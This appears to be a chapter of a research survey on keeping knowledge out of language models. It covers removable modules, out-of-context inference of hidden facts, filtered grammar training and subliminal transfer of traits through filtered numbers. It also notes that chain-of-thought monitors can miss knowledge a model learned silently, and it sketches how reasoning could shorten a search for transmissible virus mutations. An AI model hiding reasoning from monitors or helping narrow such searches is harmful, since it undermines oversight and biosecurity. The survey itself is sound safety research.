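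The researchers attribute this to absorption but haven't confirmed it. The experiment also chose the missing labels without regard to content, so the labelled half was representative of the unlabelled half. A real classifier makes more systematic mistakes. If it recognised vaccination in scientific papers but missed it in parenting forums, the module would learn mainly from the papers, and its features might not help much with the forums. In that case, the general weights would learn about vaccination from the forums, and deleting the module would not remove that knowledge. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

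### Prediction loss and the four uses

These experiments measure prediction loss, which doesn't separate naming a concept from recalling facts about it. As with token filtering, the loss also depends heavily on vocabulary. In examples from Roland and colleagues, removing a subject raised the loss mostly on specialised words such as "viral" and "scission" and hardly at all on the surrounding grammar.

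One of the story prompts comes closer to testing naming alone. In it, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a whirring sound unlike anything he has heard. The GRAM model continued the story with a small glowing alien when its module for alien stories was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module was deleted. The filtered model also produced a robot. These single samples illustrate the effect but don't show how often it happens.

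Nobody in this work tested whether a model could reason with the missing knowledge when given it in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect that their models could use supplied information much as filtered models can. Their models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so there is also no test of recall by direct questions. The experiments don't show whether a capable model could derive the deleted knowledge again.

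### Use in production models

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the GRAM results as preliminary. Anthropic hadn't applied the method to any of its production models and said it wasn't sure it ever would. The statement was still on its website on 6 October 2026.

A developer has to build the modules in from the start of training, which Roland and colleagues expect to add complexity that developers of the largest models may want to avoid. They also don't know whether the separation would survive instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If that training taught the general weights some virology, deleting the module would leave that knowledge in place.

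*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* isolates a few broad subjects, while the concurrent *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) isolates many individual facts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to unwanted behaviour that a model picks up in later training. Its largest model has 32 billion parameters, more than six times as many as the largest GRAM model, but the experiments involved fine-tuning, so they don't show that routing can confine a subject throughout the original training of a model that large.

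## Reconstructing a missing concept from what remains

Filters and removable modules can keep most text about a concept out of a model's weights, but the model still learns from everything else. A developer might exclude every text on vaccination but leave in the observations that led Jenner to the idea. Reconstruction is the hardest of the four uses to test, because the tester must be sure that neither the training data nor the prompt contained the answer.

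Out-of-context reasoning means inferring something from facts spread across the training data when none of those facts are in the prompt. Several experiments have measured it in language models, mostly with harmless puzzles.

### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could work out censored knowledge from hints left in other documents. They gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements of the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one, such as the 16,900 km from City 50337 to Sydney.

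One distance puts the city on a circle around Sydney. A second usually narrows this to two points, and a third shows which is correct. No single statement identifies Paris, so the model has to combine several. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that a close neighbour couldn't reveal the answer. They also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance so that the model couldn't match it to a remembered figure. Each coded city had about 5,000 training examples.

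The test prompts contained no distances, and the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. The training examples never mentioned food, but GPT-3.5 also gave 57% of its probability to the right local dish when the other four options came from neighbouring countries. GPT-4 did better.

A model might output "Paris" only because Paris is famous. To check for this, Treutlein and colleagues used as a baseline how often the model named each city regardless of the code in the question. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was the original model, before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model beat both baselines, and it could identify Paris even when the other options were Marseille, Lyon, Toulouse and Nice.

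This task was much easier than forming a new concept, because every prompt stated that the codes stood for real cities and the model had already learned about Paris in its original training. It only had to identify which familiar city fitted the distances. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities. It also had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. A model biased toward familiar answers might similarly miss an unfamiliar idea that fits the evidence better.

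### Coins, functions and hidden bits

The other four tasks in *Connecting the Dots* relied less on knowledge of the world.

| Task | What each training example showed | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but the researchers could tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin by the model's probabilities in 22 of 24 cases |
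| Functions | One input and output of a function with a random name | The rule, such as x + 14 | Correct definitions for most of the simple functions, with failures on more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions produced the data | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden bits was odd or even | Whether each bit was 0 or 1 | 80% probability on the right value, where guessing gives 50% |

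The parity task shows why the model has to combine examples. Suppose X1 + X2 + X3 is odd. Four sets of values fit, because either exactly one of the bits is 1 or all three are. If X1 + X2 is also odd, two sets remain, and if X2 + X3 is even as well, only X1 = 1, X2 = 0 and X3 = 0 remains. The coin task needs many more examples, because distinguishing the two biases with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips.

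In the functions task, the models could also work backwards from an output to an input, though they had never been trained to do this for those functions. They were much worse at combining two functions, even though they had been trained on such combinations of other functions. They beat the baseline by only 6% when applying one function to the result of another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting functions.

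Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked the same questions. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and no better than the baselines on locations, coins and parity. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had learned the hidden value during training, rather than recalling the examples and solving the puzzle when asked. The comparison did not allow written reasoning, which might have helped the model that had the examples in its prompt.

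The researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to reconstruct a missing concept in cases that mattered for safety, because those would require much more complex inferences. The researchers also used unusually clean training sets. A real training set mixes the relevant hints with a vast amount of unrelated text, although its variety might also help a model infer the concept.

### Facts that models fail to combine

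Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found almost no such ability in a simpler-looking test. For example, a model learns from its training data that Joe Biden was born in 1942 and that Stephen Hawking was born in the same year as Biden, and is then tested on whether it can give Hawking's year of birth.

The people in the study were invented, with names such as "ReverentDawn", so that the model would have no prior knowledge of them. Llama 2 13B was fine-tuned until it answered more than 90% of questions about the individual facts correctly, then asked about conclusions that followed from two of those facts. The table compares results when the two facts were learned in separate texts, learned side by side in one text, or supplied in the prompt.

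| What the model had to work out | Guessing | Separate texts | Same text | In the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two people share a birth year, given both years | 50% | 50.8% | 51.8% | 100% |
| A person's birth year, given the year of someone born in the same year | 5% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 100% |
| Whether two people share a birth year, given that each shares it with a third | 50% | 50.5% | 52.5% | 89.3% |

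The model could follow the argument when the prompt supplied both facts, so it didn't lack the logic. Four other models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, gave similar results. Adding worked examples of the same kind of inference to the training data helped only slightly.

Hu and colleagues then trained the model to write out the relevant facts before answering. Accuracy on the first problem rose to 93.5%, because the model could usually recall both birth years and then compare them in writing. Accuracy on the other two stayed close to chance, because they require recalling who shares a birth year with a given person, and the model never retrieved the right name. Hu and colleagues connect this with the one-way recall that may also have affected the relearning tests on invented authors.

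The two studies' results probably differ because of what training rewards. Linking City 50337 to Paris helps a model predict thousands of distances, so training strengthens that link. Working out Hawking's birth year doesn't help a model predict either of the two sentences about Biden, so training doesn't reinforce that inference. This explanation is a conjecture, since the models also differed in size and training. If it is right, a missing concept is more likely to return when it would explain a lot of the remaining text. Thousands of village records in which an unnamed practice preceded a fall in smallpox might lead a model to the idea of vaccination, while two isolated premises in different textbooks might not.

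### From observations to an explanation

Jenner reasoned from observations to the idea that would explain them, which philosophers call abduction. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a limited form of abduction in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies.

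The researchers then showed each model a conversation in which it had apparently behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked for its name. After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It had already done so 49% of the time with no examples, so Pangolin was an easy case. GPT-4o failed to identify the other two chatbots, and seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to give the right name. GPT-4o mini failed on all three.

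In another experiment, Imran and colleagues trained the models in seven rounds on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. The share of such words in GPT-4o's answers reached about 50% after four rounds if it had been given Axolotl's description, and after seven if it hadn't. But in the later rounds GPT-4o became less likely to identify itself as Axolotl, even as its behaviour became more like Axolotl's. The description evidently made the behaviour easier to learn, but it is less clear that the model learned it by recognising Axolotl.

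In this experiment, the training data contained the explanation, and only the observations were new. Removing a concept takes the explanation away, so Imran and colleagues' results show at most that a model can recognise which known idea fits the observations, not that it can invent a missing one.

### Grammar without examples

Linguists have come closer to testing models that actually lack a concept, because they can train small models from scratch and control every sentence in the training data. They distinguish direct evidence for a grammatical rule (sentences that contain the construction) from indirect evidence, which requires a learner to infer what is grammatical. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) takes this distinction from research on how children learn to speak.

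In *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) built fifteen filters for English Wikipedia. Each removed one construction or, in a few cases, only its use with particular words. One filter removed every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". A model trained on the remaining text could still learn that verbs agree with their subjects and that "of lights" can follow a noun elsewhere in a sentence. If it combined the two, it should reject "A sketch of lights don't appear".

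Researchers trained two types of language model on text from which certain grammatical constructions had been filtered out. The models were Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type, with about 67 and 68 million parameters respectively. Each test item paired a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, and a model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. On the constructions missing from their training data, the Transformers got 68.8% of the pairs right and the LSTMs 66.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Most scores were close to those of models trained on unfiltered text.

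There were some large exceptions. Training without sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" lowered accuracy on that construction by about 8 points in Transformers and 23 in LSTMs. Transformers also became 29 points less accurate at distinguishing "Only Bill would ever complain" from "Even Bill would ever complain" when trained without such uses of "only". The rest of the language apparently provides less information about which words permit "ever" than about how verbs agree.

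### "A beautiful five days"

Researchers can trace the indirect evidence more closely by studying a rare grammatical construction. English normally puts "a" before singular nouns, but allows phrases such as "a beautiful five days". In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained 97-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens, roughly as much language as a person might encounter while growing up. They found 2,448 examples of the construction, in about 0.02% of utterances, and removed them all from some models' training data.

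To pass each test, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a five days". Random guessing would pass (1/2)⁴ = 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full text scored about 70%, and models trained on text with the examples removed scored 47%. Removing the examples left (47 − 6.25)/(70 − 6.25) = 64% of the above-chance accuracy.

The search for examples to remove may have missed a few. To test whether this mattered, Misra and Mahowald added 300 examples of a scrambled construction to the training text, far more than they were likely to have missed, and the results hardly changed. They also replaced all the real examples with scrambled ones, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text reached only 37% accuracy on the scrambled pattern. Models learned the real construction better from no examples than the scrambled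 one from more than two thousand, because the rest of English provides evidence for the real one.

Misra and Mahowald then also removed related phrases to find out which ones supplied that support. Removing phrases that treat a quantity as a single thing, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way", made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average. The fact that "a" is followed by an adjective far more often than by a number also mattered. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days", which look most like the missing construction, made almost no difference. Removing the same amount of text at random had a smaller effect than removing the phrases that mattered.

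These models learned which word order is acceptable, and the study did not test whether they understood what the phrase means.

### Finding the text that carries a rule

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which phrases might matter. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for them automatically. They used influence functions, which estimate how a result would change if one sentence had been missing from the training data:

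change ≈ (1/N) · qᵀH⁻¹g.

N is the number of training sentences, g is the gradient of the loss on the sentence in question, and q is the gradient of the loss on the grammar test. H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A sentence has a large influence if learning it moves the weights in a direction that also improves the test result.

For each of their fifteen constructions, Patil and colleagues set aside the direct examples, then trained new models without the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the training text. This lowered accuracy on the construction by 3 to 44 points more (median about 12) than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the sentences that supported one construction barely affected accuracy on most others.

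For the five constructions with enough direct examples, removing 60,000 direct examples did less harm than removing the influential indirect sentences. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers chose the direct examples at random and left others in the text. It still shows that the most obvious material doesn't always matter most.

The influential sentences shared few words with the test sentences. They scored only 15% to 33% higher on word overlap than random sentences, but matched parts of the construction's structure 4.7 times as often. A word list like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would miss such sentences. Factual subjects have more distinctive vocabulary than grammar, so this may be less of a problem for a biology filter.

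Dai and colleagues also show why a small loss can be misleading. Even with the full training text, their models got only 31% of pairs right on the use of "ever" in questions, worse than guessing. Filtering can hardly reveal whether a model can reconstruct a rule that it doesn't learn from direct examples either. They also cite several studies in which models generalised weakly or not at all, including *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*

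### A preference hidden in numbers

Filtered text can also transmit a trait that no reader could infer from it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student's preference for owls also increased, but only when it started from the same base model as the teacher.

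A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Let the student have weights θ and the teacher θ + εd, where d is the direction in which acquiring the trait moved the weights and ε is small. For any prompt, their outputs differ by about εJd, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to the weights. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student's weights by ηεJᵀJd. The part of that movement that lies along d is proportional to

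dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²,

which can't be negative. Learning to copy the teacher on any subject therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's weights, and so towards its trait. If the student starts from different weights, its outputs respond to changes in other ways, and the argument no longer holds.

The student model already had the concept of an owl and acquired only a preference, so this isn't reconstruction in the sense of the vaccination example. Still, the result limits how far developers can rely on filtering when one model writes the training data for another. Lee and colleagues' distilled students, which resisted relearning, started from random weights, so this kind of transfer was mostly unavailable to them.

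### Whether dangerous knowledge can be removed alone

Barez et al. and Shumailov et al. argue against removal on the grounds that a capable model can rebuild dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge it needs for legitimate work. For example, a model that can help design a vaccine needs to know how viruses infect cells. *Connecting the Dots* supports one step of the argument by showing that a model can combine scattered hints into something no single document states.

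A fact can follow from other knowledge in principle and still be hard to work out. O'Brien and colleagues defend filtering partly by arguing that a model needs precise facts to be useful in biology. Scientists often spent years in the laboratory establishing such facts, even though they already knew the general principles.

Some of this disagreement comes from differences in how much information the retained text contains about the missing item. Information theory measures the remaining uncertainty with the conditional entropy H(Y | R), where Y is the missing answer and R is all the retained text. If the text gives no clue to the year the World Health Organization was founded beyond the century, the uncertainty is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. However well a model reasons, it can only guess, with a 1% chance of being right. The distances to Paris, by contrast, leave almost no uncertainty,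 so the model only has to work out the answer.

Names, dates, passwords and the details of one person's life are therefore good candidates for removal, provided that the filter also catches texts that imply them. For example, a single report that the World Health Organization celebrated its seventieth anniversary in 2018 would reveal its founding year. Grammatical rules are poor candidates because traces of them appear throughout the language. General ideas such as vaccination are probably poor candidates too, since a few common observations point towards them.

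Much dangerous knowledge can be only partly inferred from other knowledge. Physics and biology determine which mutation makes a virus spread more easily, for example, but nobody can work out the answer from a textbook alone. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible mutations, one of them works, and each takes a week to test. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average. A model that couldn't identify the right mutation, but could reason its way to a shortlist of ten that included it, would cut this to five or six weeks.

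A model without the concept of vaccination might propose using cowpox against smallpox from what milkmaids told their doctors. But without trials like Jenner's, it couldn't know how much material to use, how long the protection would last or how often the procedure would harm someone.

A model that reasons better can reconstruct more of what the retained text determines, or nearly determines. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in *Connecting the Dots*, and GPT-4o succeeded once where GPT-4o mini never did, although two comparisons between commercial models can't establish a trend. Writing out intermediate steps may matter more than size. It raised the accuracy of Hu and colleagues' model on one problem from chance to 93.5%, and current reasoning models write at length before they answer. All these results come from older models, so their failures are weak evidence about what today's models can't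 do.

The two ways of reconstructing a concept also differ in how easy they are to detect. When a model writes out a long derivation, a monitor can read it, as Rathi and Radford hoped. But Treutlein and colleagues' models had already learned the answer during training, and could use it to recommend a dish without writing the city's name.
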